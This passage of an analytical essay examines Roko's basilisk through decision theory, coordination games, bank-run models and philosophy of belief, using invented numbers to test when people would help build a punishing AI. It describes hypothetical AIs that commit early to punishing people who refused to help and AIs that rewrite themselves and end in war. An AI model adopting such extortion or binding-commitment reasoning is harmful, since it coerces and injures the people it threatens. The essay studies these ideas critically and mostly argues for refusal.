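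A person's resolve doesn't have to be perfect either. The formula for *r* also works for one person if *r* is the chance that this person gives in. If *g* and *k* are equal, a person who would refuse six times out of ten isn't worth threatening. If *g* is 99, the person has to refuse more than 99% of the time, which is hard for someone who is terrified.

### Races to commit first

If whoever commits first wins, everyone has a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing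 the steering wheel out of the window before the other does, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo describes two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. Both have adopted something like Yudkowsky's advice to resist threats, but they define bullying slightly differently. Each uses a different mathematical rule for a fair division and treats a demand for more than its own rule allows as an attack. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

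This also suggests how the basilisk might end up punishing people who refuse. An AI might commit itself to punishing them very early, before it had considered whether they would give in, and then be stuck with a policy that gains it nothing. Existing later than its targets wouldn't prevent this, because Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean the order in which agents learn about each other and make their commitments, not the order of calendar dates.

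Still, an AI has much more to gain by racing against other powerful agents than against people who made their choices decades ago. It would also have to commit before learning how those people had responded, which would be difficult for any AI that had learned about the world from human writing. Kokotajlo considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments too, and so would be harmless. He hopes this is right but doesn't want to count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He once resolved to follow whatever policy would have looked best before he learned the details of his situation, and he is now glad he couldn't really bind himself to it.

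### What nobody has proved

Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that people should treat it as obvious that they should ignore blackmail until a better version of his decision theory allowed a formal proof. Nobody appears to have published such a proof by 2026. Wei Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was really not sure his updateless decision theory was on the right track, and he listed commitment races among the unsolved problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that republished Kokotajlo's post, was still setting out a research agenda related to the problem in April 2026.

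Some philosophers reject this family of theories altogether. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published the referee's report he had written for a philosophy journal on a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He thinks their account is wrong, quite apart from its difficulty in attracting interest from academic philosophers.

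The missing proof doesn't make the basilisk likely. If logical decision theories are mistaken and the AI follows causal decision theory, it has no reason to punish anyone for the past. The threat works only if the AI follows a logical theory, the theory allows extortion, and a human can know enough about the AI to make punishment worthwhile for it. If, for illustration, the chances of these are 1 in 2, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, then *f* is 1 in 20,000.

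If the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of punishing refusal if it does exist, then a penalty as bad as losing a billion days makes the expected loss from refusing 50 days. Someone who maximises expected value would give up one day to avoid that. A good argument that the AI probably won't punish is therefore not enough for someone who sets no limit on the size of the penalty.

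But a person who gives in for this reason shouldn't expect to lose only a day. An AI that knows they would give up as much as 50 days has no reason to ask for one when it could ask for 49. Other AIs could make the same demand. And people who give in because of a small remaining risk make *r* greater than zero, so they help to keep the risk in existence. To take this into account, a person has to choose a policy for all such threats rather than judge each one separately.

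### Refusing the mugger

Refusing to pay also discourages Pascal's muggers, at least the ordinary ones. Telling the story takes a mugger almost no effort, and he does nothing when his victim refuses, so *k* is close to zero. He might profit even if only one victim in 10,000 paid. If everybody refused, people would stop telling the story.

However, refusing doesn't lower the chance that a particular mugger has magic powers, and it might even raise it. Suppose there is one real wizard for every quadrillion frauds who make the same threat, and that a general policy of refusal drives away 99.9% of the frauds but not the wizard. The next person to make the threat then has a 1 in a trillion chance of being the wizard, a thousand times higher than before.

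A real wizard would also gain nothing by killing 3^^^^3 people after his victim had refused, so he might not do it. But if there is even a one in a million chance that he would, dividing 3^^^^3 by a million makes no noticeable difference. Refusing the basilisk, by contrast, removes a reason for the AI to punish people and withholds help that might have gone into building it.

Bostrom's mugger makes Pascal an offer instead of threatening him, so anyone who accepts every beneficial trade and ignores every threat would have to treat it as a trade. Pascal needs some other reason to refuse, such as a threshold below which he ignores probabilities or a limit on how much happiness can be worth to him.

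## The case that the danger is a coordination problem

If people would build the basilisk only because they were afraid of it, then the chance that it gets built depends on what they expect one another to do. Someone who expects everybody else to ignore it has nothing to fear and so ignores it too, while someone who expects everybody else to help build it has a lot to fear and may help as well. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it. Economists call such situations coordination problems.

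### Stags and hares

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a group of men hunting a stag. The hunt succeeds only if everyone stays at his post, but if a hare runs past one of them, he will go after it. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) turns this into a game for two hunters. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3, whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

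Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and so hunts hare. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too.

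Helping the basilisk is like hunting hare in a stag hunt, and refusing is like hunting stag. A helper makes the same sacrifice whatever other people do, and is safe if the AI spares those who helped. If everybody refuses, nobody builds the AI and nobody loses anything, which is the best possible result. But a person who refuses while many others help may be punished.

David Hume thought two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they shared, but that a thousand people could not. Refusing the basilisk might take the cooperation of millions. However, Hume's neighbours had to dig, whereas people can refuse the basilisk by carrying on with their lives, as most already do without having heard of it.

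### Why a healthy bank can fail

A bank run shows how people can leave a good equilibrium for a bad one. Banks let depositors withdraw their money at any time, but they lend most of it out for long periods and lose money if they have to recall the loans early. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows that, as a result, even a healthy bank will fail if depositors expect it to.

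Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example of a bank with 100 depositors who put in $1 each. The bank's investments double in value if it keeps them to the end, but if it sells them early it only gets its money back. It offers depositors $1.28 if they withdraw early and $1.813 if they wait. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, and paying them takes $32. The remaining $68 grows to $136, so the other 75 depositors get $1.813 each, which is more than they would have got by withdrawing early.

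Now suppose that a depositor who could wait expects 60 people to withdraw early. Paying them would use up $76.80. The remaining $23.20 would grow to $46.40, or $1.16 for each of the 40 people who waited, so the depositor would do better to take $1.28 now. Withdrawing early becomes the better choice once more than 56.25% of depositors are expected to do it. If 79 or more withdraw, nothing is left for anyone else.

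The bank's investments are equally good in both cases. The only difference is what depositors expect each other to do, and Diamond and Dybvig point out that almost anything could change those expectations. A run might start after a bad earnings report, trouble at another bank, or "even sunspots". Diamond adds that a false newspaper story could start one even if many depositors knew it was false, because they might expect the others to believe it. Similarly, a person who finds the basilisk ridiculous might have a reason to help build it if they thought enough other people took it seriously.

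The economist Irving Fisher explained bank runs differently in 1911. He thought depositors hurried to withdraw because the bank's assets had already lost value and no longer covered what it owed them. People can disagree about the basilisk in the same way. If somebody is likely to build a punishing AI even if nobody fears it, fear adds to a danger that already exists, but otherwise the danger comes entirely from the fear.

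Deposit insurance prevents runs by guaranteeing that depositors will get their money whatever the others do. Nobody gains by running, so in the simplest version of the model the government never has to pay. Diamond and Dybvig wrote in 1983 that such institutions had prevented bank runs in the United States since the 1930s, although deposits too large for the insurance to cover were still vulnerable. That record fits their theory, but it doesn't rule out Fisher's, because insured depositors have no reason to run from a bad bank either.

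### How many helpers it takes

A small model with invented numbers shows how the same thing could happen with the basilisk. A million people each decide whether to give up one day, *c*, to help build the AI. The chance that the AI is built equals *s*, the share of people who help. If it is built, there is a probability *f* that it imposes a penalty *P* on everyone who refused. It never punishes helpers. People care only about themselves. Let *f* be 1 in 1,000 and *P* be a million days, so *f* × *P* is 1,000 days, or 1,000*c*.

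A person who helps loses *c*, while a person who refuses expects to lose *s* × *f* × *P*. So helping is in a person's own interest when

*s* × *f* × *P* > *c*.

This is the inequality from *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* with the reward removed, *f* included, and the share of helpers in place of a fixed probability. If nobody helps, people lose nothing by refusing and helping takes a day, so the situation is stable because nobody has a reason to start. It is also stable if everybody helps, since anyone who refused would lose 1,000 days and helping still takes only one.

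The tipping share between them is *c*/(*fP*), here 0.1%, or 1,000 people. If 900 people help, a person who refuses expects to lose 0.9 of a day, so the helpers would do better to stop. If 1,100 people help, the expected loss rises to 1.1 days, and others have a reason to join in. Each new helper then makes refusing more dangerous for everyone who still refuses, which Seel calls a "self-reinforcing dynamic". Below the tipping share it runs in reverse, because each person who stops helping makes refusing safer.

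Two people could agree about *c*, *f* and *P* and still make opposite choices if one expects 100 helpers and the other expects 10,000. They have different expectations of other people, but neither has made a mistake about AI or expected value. More information about the machine wouldn't settle which of them is right.

In Diamond's bank, the number of people withdrawing has to rise from 25 in 100 to 57 before the others should join them. In the basilisk model, the number of helpers has to rise only from zero to slightly more than 1,000 in a million, so a much smaller change in expectations would upset the good equilibrium. A larger penalty lowers the number of helpers needed. If *P* is a billion days, the tipping share is one in a million, so a single helper would make everybody else indifferent. With any larger penalty, that one helper would give everybody else a reason to help.

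People could safely refuse to help if they were certain that nobody else would, but nobody can be certain what a million strangers will do. Pascal's reasoning therefore applies again, because a large enough penalty for refusing makes helping worthwhile, however small the share of people you expect to help.

Even if no one helped out of fear, somebody might build the AI for another reason. Call the chance of this *b*. Refusing then carries an expected loss of at least *b* × *f* × *P*, whatever other people do. With 1,000 days at stake, a *b* of more than 0.1% gives a selfish person a reason to help even if nobody else does, so the situation in which nobody helps is no longer stable.

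Deposit insurance suggests a way to keep everyone refusing. If a government could guarantee that the chance of anybody building the AI would stay below 0.1%, however many people tried to help, the expected penalty for refusing would be less than a day. Nobody would then help, and the government would have no project to stop. A bank can stop runs in a similar way by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask for their money. Diamond notes that the difficulty is convincing depositors beforehand that the bank will do this. A government would have the same difficulty, and a person who imagined a penalty a thousand times worse would want the chance kept a thousand times lower.

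### What helpers do to everyone else

So far, people in the model care only about themselves. But each person who helps makes the AI more likely to be built, which increases the danger to everyone who refuses.

Suppose that 1% of the million people are helping. A person who refuses expects to lose 10 days, and helping takes one day, so a new helper comes out nine days ahead. But the new helper also raises by one in a million the chance that the AI is built. About 990,000 other people are still refusing, and each of them has 1,000 days at stake, so their combined expected loss rises by 990 days. After subtracting the helper's gain, the group as a whole is 981 days worse off.

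More generally, a new helper pays *c*, escapes an expected loss of *s* × *f* × *P*, and adds (1 − *s*) × *f* × *P* to the expected losses of others. Helping therefore benefits people as a whole only if

(2*s* − 1) × *f* × *P* > *c*.

If fewer than half of the people are helping, 2*s* − 1 is negative, so the left-hand side is negative too. A larger penalty *P* then gives an impartial person, who weighs everyone's losses equally, a stronger reason not to help. A selfish person, by contrast, always has a reason to help if the penalty is big enough and somebody else is helping.

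| Share already helping | Loss from refusing | Loss from helping | Change in everyone's total losses if one more person helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1 day | +1,001 days |
| 0.1% | 1 day | 1 day | +999 days |
| 1% | 10 days | 1 day | +981 days |
| 50% | 500 days | 1 day | +1 day |
| Almost everybody | 1,000 days | 1 day | −999 days |

In the last row, almost everybody is helping, so the AI is nearly certain to exist and a new helper endangers hardly any refusers. The main effect of helping is then that the AI has one fewer victim. But people would still be better off if they all stopped together, because they lose a million days between them if everybody helps and none if nobody does. The worst result is in the middle. If half of them help, the helpers lose 500,000 days and the refusers expect to lose 250 million.

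A person needs only a little altruism to refuse. Suppose you care about a stranger's loss only 1% as much as your own. When 1% of people are helping, you would refuse to join them, because the harm you would do to others counts as 9.9 days to you and you would gain only nine.

Even this slight concern for others puts a lower limit on the tipping share. If you give other people's losses a weight of *w*, helping is worthwhile for you only when *s* is greater than

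(*w* + *c*/(*fP*)) / (1 + *w*).

With a *w* of 0.01, the tipping share is about 1.1% in the example. As the penalty grows without limit, *c*/(*fP*) approaches zero, but the tipping share falls only to about 0.99%. If everybody cared this much about strangers, nobody could set off the stampede just by imagining a worse torture, because at least 9,900 people in the million would have to be helping already.

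Seel's remark about selfishness is therefore quite important. Ordinary people give money to strangers, so a weight of 1% doesn't seem too much to expect of them. But a terrified person may not be thinking about strangers at all, and the people who care least about others would be the first to help.

The model also leaves out anything else the AI would do. Roko's original AI was supposed to bring enormous benefits. If its arrival were worth more than 981 days to the average person, helping would benefit people as a whole even when only 1% were helping. But then those benefits would be the reason to help, and an impartial person would not need a threat. If the AI would do general harm, the case for refusing is even stronger.

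Someone could also work against the AI. Suppose a day's opposition lowers the chance of building it by one in a million. If 1% of people are helping to build it, that day saves everybody else about 990 days in total, but saves the person opposing it only a thousandth of a day. A purely selfish person would therefore never oppose the AI, even though the total benefit far outweighs the effort.

### Which equilibrium people would end up in

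The model has two stable outcomes and doesn't seem to determine which one people would reach. Morris and Shin (2000) argue in *Global Games* that this is often because the model is too simple. It assumes that people know exactly what is at stake and what everyone else will do. If each person instead has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the stakes, often only one stable outcome remains.

They illustrate this with a game from the economists Carlsson and van Damme. Two people each decide whether to invest. Investing earns θ if they both do it, and θ − 1 if only one does. Staying out earns nothing. If θ is above 1, each should invest whatever the other does, and if it is below 0, neither should. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

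Now suppose that each person sees θ with a small random error. Anyone whose estimate is below 0 will stay out. If your estimate is exactly 0, the other person's is as likely to be below 0 as above it, so there is at least a 50% chance that they will stay out. You would expect to lose at least half a unit by investing, so you stay out too. Someone whose estimate is slightly above 0 can foresee this and will stay out for the same reason, and the argument repeats for higher and higher estimates. A matching argument works down from 1, where people are sure to invest, and the two meet at 1/2. So however small the errors are, each person invests if their estimate is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below.

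In similar games with many players, people act as if every share of players who invest, from none to all, were equally likely. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* reaches the same result without assuming a particular kind of error, as long as people cannot perfectly distinguish between nearly identical situations.

If this rule applied to the basilisk, everybody would give up a day to escape a danger that existed only because everybody was helping. A person who thinks that every share of helpers is equally likely expects half of the others to help. That person would expect to lose 500 days by refusing and one day by helping. The rule favours helping whenever *f* × *P* is more than two days.

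However, the rule doesn't apply to the model in its simplest form. In the investment game, the argument that moves down from 1 has to start from the possibility that θ is so high that a person should invest even if the other doesn't. There is no such starting point if only frightened helpers can bring the AI into existence. When nobody else helps, a person who refuses isn't punished, however large the threatened penalty is. So people can go on refusing whatever their private estimates are.

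The argument has a starting point again if there is any chance *b* that somebody will build the AI anyway. If *b* is one in a million, a person who estimates *f* × *P* at more than a million days should help even if nobody else does. A person whose estimate is slightly lower expects that some of the others have higher estimates and will help, and so should help too. Repeated enough times, this reasoning applies even to people who think that only three days are at stake.

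But if people's estimates are typically wrong by about a day, each step can lower the estimate by less than ten days, so getting from a million down to three takes more than 100,000 steps. Each person has to believe that the others believe that the others believe, and so on, that somebody might consider the stakes enormous. Morris and Shin offer the rule about equally likely shares as a shortcut for predicting what people will do, and don't claim that people actually reason through all these steps. The shortcut may be reasonable for traders who deal in the same market every day, but it is much less convincing for people who will face the basilisk once, if ever.

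People also have information in common. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* describes the objection that, in most economic settings where coordination matters, people's dealings produce public information, such as market prices, that they can use to coordinate. Anyone can see that there are no crowds trying to fund a punishing AI. If everybody knows this, and knows that everybody else knows it, they don't have to treat every share of helpers as equally likely. They can expect the share to stay close to zero, which gives each of them a reason not to help. But public information could also encourage people to help. Morris and Shin note that a public announcement can have a large effect even if it tells people nothing new, because each person learns that everybody else has heard it. A widely watched broadcast about crowds of frightened donors could therefore have more effect than the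 same news spread privately.

Skyrms asks which outcome people would reach if they didn't reason it out, but gradually adopted whatever had been working best. If nearly everybody hunts hare, hunting hare works better, so the group keeps doing it. If people also sometimes make mistakes or try something new, the group moves back and forth between the stag and hare equilibria, but when mistakes are rare it spends almost all of its time hunting hare. The basilisk model has a similar imbalance. Slightly more than 1,000 mistaken helpers are enough to move the million people from refusing to helping, but once everyone helps, more than 999,000 would have to stop before the group went back to refusing.

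Skyrms's hunters, however, play repeatedly, and they only go hungry when the hunt fails. Once somebody has built the basilisk, people can't return to the earlier equilibrium by changing their minds. The remedy that works best in his models is to let hunters choose their partners. If they learn quickly whom to choose, the stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the hare hunters may start to imitate them. This remedy doesn't work against the basilisk, because a person who associates only with people who refuse to build it is still in danger from the AI that everybody else is building.

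Skyrms cites experimental evidence that people will hunt stag even when doing so is risky, but he also cites experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) as evidence for Hume's view that this kind of cooperation is harder in a large group than between two people. The second finding is more relevant to the basilisk, because a small minority of helpers could upset the good equilibrium. But laboratory players know what each choice pays and have to take a deliberate risk to cooperate, while most people refuse the basilisk without thinking of it as a risk. The experiments may therefore make it seem harder to keep refusing than it is.

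### Why anyone would build a punishing AI

One LessWrong commenter accepts that the popular version of the basilisk is a coordination problem, but thinks that another coordination problem defeats it. People can't coordinate on building an AI until they have some idea of what kind to build. Nobody has to fear being left out unless people have already settled on an AI that punishes those who stayed out. It is hard to see why they would settle on that, since if they can coordinate, they could build an AI that punishes nobody, or build none.

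The model can include this objection. Suppose the people who help build an AI disagree so much about its design that it has only a 1 in 100 chance of being a punishing one. The tipping share then rises from 0.1% to 10%, or 100,000 people. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, helping would not be worthwhile even if everyone else helped, because the expected loss from refusing would be at most a tenth of a day.

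Fear doesn't obviously improve these chances. A frightened donor wants the AI to spare its helpers, but has no reason to want it to punish anyone else. If all the donors could meet, they would surely agree to remove the punishment from the design. The bank's depositors have no such option, since the bank has already lent out their money.

Horosphere replied that people wouldn't have to choose a punishing AI. The worry was about a future superintelligence that wanted people to have hastened its creation, whatever its builders intended. Horosphere also expected somebody to build it. The commenter answered that wanting to exist doesn't imply extortion, and that if such an AI was coming, its arrival would be a far more serious problem than any blackmail it might attempt.

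They were in effect disagreeing about *b*, the chance that somebody builds the AI even if nobody helps out of fear. In a comment, a reader of LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* page sets *b* to zero by claiming that the AI "cannot exist if humans do not cooperate to create it". But people could cooperate without fearing the AI. Companies racing one another, for example, might build a dangerous AI for profit.

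A large *b* weakens the coordination argument considerably. If *b* is 1%, a person who refuses loses at least 10 days in the example, so a selfish person should help even if everybody else refuses. The case for helping then depends on *f*, the chance that an AI built for other reasons would punish people who hadn't helped. If *f* were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the minimum loss from refusing would be only a hundredth of a day. The model treats *f* as fixed, although an AI's reason to punish may depend on how many people give in.

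### If the assumptions are wrong

The chance of building the AI may not rise steadily with the number of helpers. Suppose that the project achieves nothing until 10% of people help, and is then certain to succeed. Someone who refuses loses nothing if 9% are helping, but loses 1,000 days if 10% are. The tipping share therefore stays at 10% however terrible the penalty is, so imagining a worse one no longer makes the threat more effective. But this protects people only if they know how much help the project needs. Someone who thinks there is a one in a million chance that 1% would be enough can again imagine a penalty that makes helping worthwhile when 1% are helping.

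The assumption that helpers are safe is also doubtful. *Overton's Basilisk* compares the basilisk to political movements that settle old scores after they win, citing the Soviet Union and Robespierre's Reign of Terror. Like the basilisk, a revolution can depend on expectations. If people think it will succeed and punish those who stood aside, they have a reason to join, and their joining makes success more likely. But joining early did not save Georges Danton, a leader of the French Revolution, whom the revolutionary government guillotined in 1794.

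Suppose that helping removes only a tenth of the danger to the helper. When everybody helps, each person gives up a day and still expects to lose 900 more. Anyone who stopped would expect to lose 1,000, so nobody stops, although they would all be 901 days better off if nobody had started. The tipping share also rises, from 0.1% to 1%. If the AI would kill everyone, including its builders, helping gives no protection, so a selfish person has no reason to help, however many others do.

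The same LessWrong reader suggested that a "grey" AI, which rewards its builders and tortures people who imagined it but did not build it, would put people back in the prisoner's dilemma, but adding a reward is not enough. If nobody else is helping, one person's day of work raises the chance of the AI by only one in a million, so a reward of 1,000 days has an expected value of a thousandth of a day. Refusing is still better in that case, and there are still two equilibria.

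A real prisoner's dilemma arises if somebody may build the AI anyway and it would also harm everyone, including its helpers. Suppose *b* is 1% and the AI's existence would take 100 days from each person, in addition to any punishment. If everybody refuses, each person expects to lose 11 days, ten from possible punishment and one from the general harm. A single person who helps expects to lose only two, one from helping and one from the general harm. Helping is therefore better for each person whatever the others do. But if everybody helps, the AI is certain to exist and each person loses 101 days. Trust wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because someone who was sure that everyone else would refuse could still save nine days by helping. Selfish people would need a way to stop one another from helping, such as a ban with penalties.

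## Whether one person's belief matters, and whether it can be chosen

Each of the million people in the coordination model could raise the AI's chance of existing by one in a million, whatever the others did. Many projects instead need a minimum total contribution to succeed. When a town raises money for a bridge, one more donor matters only if the total would otherwise fall just short. A person's pivotal chance is the probability that their act decides the outcome, and it can be very different from the probability of the outcome.

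### When one helper decides the outcome

Suppose that you are one of 1,000 people who could help, and that the project succeeds if at least 500 of you do. Your help decides the matter only if exactly 499 of the other 999 help. With fewer, the project fails even if you join, and with more, it succeeds without you. If each of the others independently helps with probability *q*, your pivotal chance is

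C(999, 499) × *q*^499 × (1 − *q*)^500,

where C(999, 499) is the number of ways to choose 499 people out of 999, or about 1.35 × 10^299.

| Chance that each other person helps | Chance that the AI exists without your help | Chance that your help decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically zero | About 1 in 10^701 |
| 40% | Less than 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 23 billion |
| 50% | 50% | About 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
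| 60% | Practically 100% | About 1 in 35 billion |
| 90% | Practically 100% | About 2 in 10^224 |

Your chance of settling whether the AI exists depends on how likely the others are to help, even if your own work stays the same. If each of them has a 50% chance of helping, your chance is 1 in 40, which is an ordinary sort of risk. If each has only a 1% chance, yours is about 10^−701, far smaller than the 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) that Pascal gave his mugger.

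The smallest of these figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they assume you know exactly how likely strangers are to help. If you knew nothing about *q* and thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, then every number of helpers from 0 to 999 would be equally likely too, and your pivotal chance would be exactly 1 in 1,000. If you are almost sure that *q* is 1%, but allow a one in a million chance that you know nothing about it, your pivotal chance is about 1 in a billion, which is still small but far larger than 10^−701.

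### One vote in 60 million

Elections are the best-studied case of this kind. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, the paper multiplies the chance that the winner would need that state by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. It uses forecasts based on the latest polls a week before the election. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

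Whether such a chance is worth anything depends on whose interests the voter counts. Suppose that the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. For a selfish voter, the average vote is then worth $1,000 divided by 60 million, or about a six-hundredth of a cent. For someone who cares equally about everybody, it is worth $300 billion divided by 60 million, or $5,000. (A vote also changes the winner's margin, which may affect how much authority the winner has afterwards.)

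*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an EA Forum post, points out that people routinely insure against risks of about one in a million and take steps to prevent them. It suggests that risks at least that likely shouldn't prompt worries about Pascal's mugging. An average vote is 60 times less likely than that to matter, yet few people think voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. Someone who discounts probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would need another reason to vote.

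### High risk and little influence

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues against both the people who dismiss AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging and those who reply that it can't be one because the chance of an AI catastrophe is high. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is 1 in a bajillion, but the coin will decide the fates of 10 bajillion people. The stranger says this can't be a mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%.

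That is no reason to give him your wallet. The 50% is the same whether or not you do, and the chance that giving it to him would save everybody is still 1 in a bajillion.

Thornley thinks that a person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is much better than this, because almost anybody is at most about four steps away from a president or the head of an AI company. But if each person in the chain has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the next one's mind, the message has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting through all four steps. Though not astronomically small, that is lower than the chance that a single vote in New Mexico is decisive. Someone who intervenes could also make a catastrophe more likely by mistake, and would have to subtract the chance of that.

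### Complying and preventing

A frightened person who wants to escape the basilisk's punishment can have reason to help even if their help has no chance of deciding whether the AI comes to exist. As in the coordination model, suppose that helping takes one day and that refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 days if the AI exists. If each of the other 999 people has a 60% chance of helping, the AI is practically certain to exist, so helping saves a net 999 days, even though the chance that this person's help brings the AI into existence is only 1 in 35 billion.

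Thornley's test still applies to this person, but they need to make a difference to whether they themselves are punished. If the AI were certain to exist but had only a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of punishing anybody, complying would still be giving in to a mugging.

Somebody who wants to prevent the threat does need some chance that their own choice decides whether the AI is created. If the others each have a 50% chance of helping, a selfish person should still help, since it saves them 499 days on average. But helping also carries a 2.5% risk of creating the AI, in which case 500 people have refused and each expects to lose 1,000 days. The total expected harm to them is about 12,600 days, which is a strong reason not to help. If the others each have a 60% chance of helping, that harm falls to just over one second. An impartial person would then help too, since refusing would save other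 people practically nothing and put one more person at risk.

That conclusion seems wrong, because the AI exists only if enough people help, and the reasoning treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If 200 of the 1,000 people agreed to refuse, all 500 helpers would have to come from the other 800. If each of those 800 had a 60% chance of helping, the chance of getting 500 helpers would be only about 8%. The 200 would therefore probably stop the project together, even though each has almost no influence alone. One commenter on Thornley's post made a similar point by imagining a huge number of wallets, each with a tiny chance of saving everybody. If handing them all over would certainly make a large difference, it would be silly for everyone to refuse because each wallet's chance was so small. Another commenter noted that arguments about AI risk are usually about what governments should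 do, and governments can do much more than one person in an alley.

Under logical decision theories, if 199 of the others reason exactly as you do, you might treat your decision as settling what all 200 of you do. But few people have good evidence that 199 strangers reason exactly as they do, especially about something this odd.

All of this is about who gets the AI built. But a person can also refuse so that the AI has no reason to threaten them, and that doesn't depend on 499 other people.

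### Belief, action and speech

A project to build the AI needs money and work, which are equally useful whether or not the people who supply them believe in the threat. Someone who thinks punishment is very unlikely may help anyway, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Philosophers call this acceptance, or acting as if something were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), people can accept something without believing it, for example out of politeness or because the stakes are high. A reader can also be convinced that the basilisk is coming and worry about it without doing anything to help.

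Telling other people about the threat can have much larger effects than privately believing in it. In the example with 1,000 people, if each has a 45% chance of helping, the AI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing. If a frightening broadcast raises everyone's chance of helping to 55%, the AI's chance of existing rises to more than 99.9%. The broadcaster's own day of work could raise that chance by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

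The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford thought people had a duty to guard against unsupported beliefs as they would against a pestilence, which might infect them and then the rest of the town. He was writing about belief in general, but the comparison suits a threat that grows as more people believe it. The comparison applies less clearly to discussing the threat, since someone who explains why the basilisk is implausible also tells more people about it.

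### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

A person normally has to look at the evidence before believing what it supports. This is harder if the belief affects what is true, because part of the evidence is missing until the person has made up their mind.

In his 1896 lecture *On the Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James defended a right to believe ahead of the evidence in some cases. The choice has to be "forced", meaning it can't be avoided, "momentous", meaning it matters and can't easily be undone, and "living", meaning both possibilities seem real to the person choosing. If the evidence cannot settle such a choice, James thought that people's hopes and fears may and must settle it, because leaving the question open is also a choice and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

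James did not think this made every threat worth obeying. He imagined a letter from the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, that promised infinite happiness to those who acknowledged him and darkness to everyone else. The letter has the same logic as Pascal's wager, but James said it would not move his American audience because the hypothesis was dead for them. He measured how alive a hypothesis is by a person's willingness to act on it. The basilisk is just as dead for most people who hear of it, but a dead hypothesis may still be true, and how alive it is can vary from reader to reader.

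James's most persuasive cases are those where belief helps create the fact. In a passage reproduced in The Daily Omnivore's *The Will to Believe* (2013), he observes that whether you come to like me often depends on whether I assume you do and treat you accordingly. If I wait for proof, I will probably never get it. His essay "The Sentiment of Rationality" describes a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap. He jumps well and lives if he expects to succeed, but hesitates and falls if he doubts it. *Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)* records James's conclusion that "the part of wisdom clearly is to believe what one desires".

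This advice supports disbelief in the basilisk. Either belief could come true if everyone held it, but only believing in the basilisk would leave people with an AI that tortures them.

But a climber's leap depends on the climber, whereas the AI depends on hundreds of people. James restricted his conclusion to "truths dependent on our personal action", a phrase that *The Will to Believe by William James* quotes from the end of the lecture. He also considered groups. He wrote that a few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else joins in, and that nobody would try to rob trains if all the passengers believed the others would rise with them. The passengers face the same coordination problem as the people the AI depends on, but if only one passenger believes the others will join in, that passenger will resist alone.

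The philosopher J. David Velleman takes the idea much further. According to Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks that an intention simply is a belief that you will do something, and that you will do it as a result of believing it. If you think "I'll have soup for lunch", you will have soup, and the same goes for a sandwich. The two predictions contradict each other, but you would be right to make either. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. It requires only that a correct description of the present doesn't force you to describe the future in one particular way, so you could have it even if the laws of nature fix the future.

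Not every self-fulfilling belief is an intention. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* mentions an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep. The belief may well keep him awake, but he doesn't intend to stay awake, because he doesn't want the belief to come true. If fear of the basilisk led people to build it, that fear would be much more like the insomniac's belief than like choosing lunch.

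Antill's *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018) objects that Velleman's argument conflates two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Suppose you will have soup if you believe you will, and a sandwich if you believe that instead. You know that whichever belief you form will be true, but you still have no evidence about which lunch you will have. Antill argues that if belief aims at finding out what is true, nobody can or should choose a self-fulfilling belief for its practical benefits. Several other philosophers have adopted some or all of Velleman's position, and Antill grants that one could defend it by giving up the idea that reasons for a belief must show that it is true.

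### What accuracy recommends

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what people should believe in such cases if they cared only about accuracy. In one of her examples, Bob is about to leap across a chasm. If his confidence that he will make it is *x*, his chance of making it is also *x*. A common way to score a prediction is to square its distance from the truth, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Bob's expected error is then

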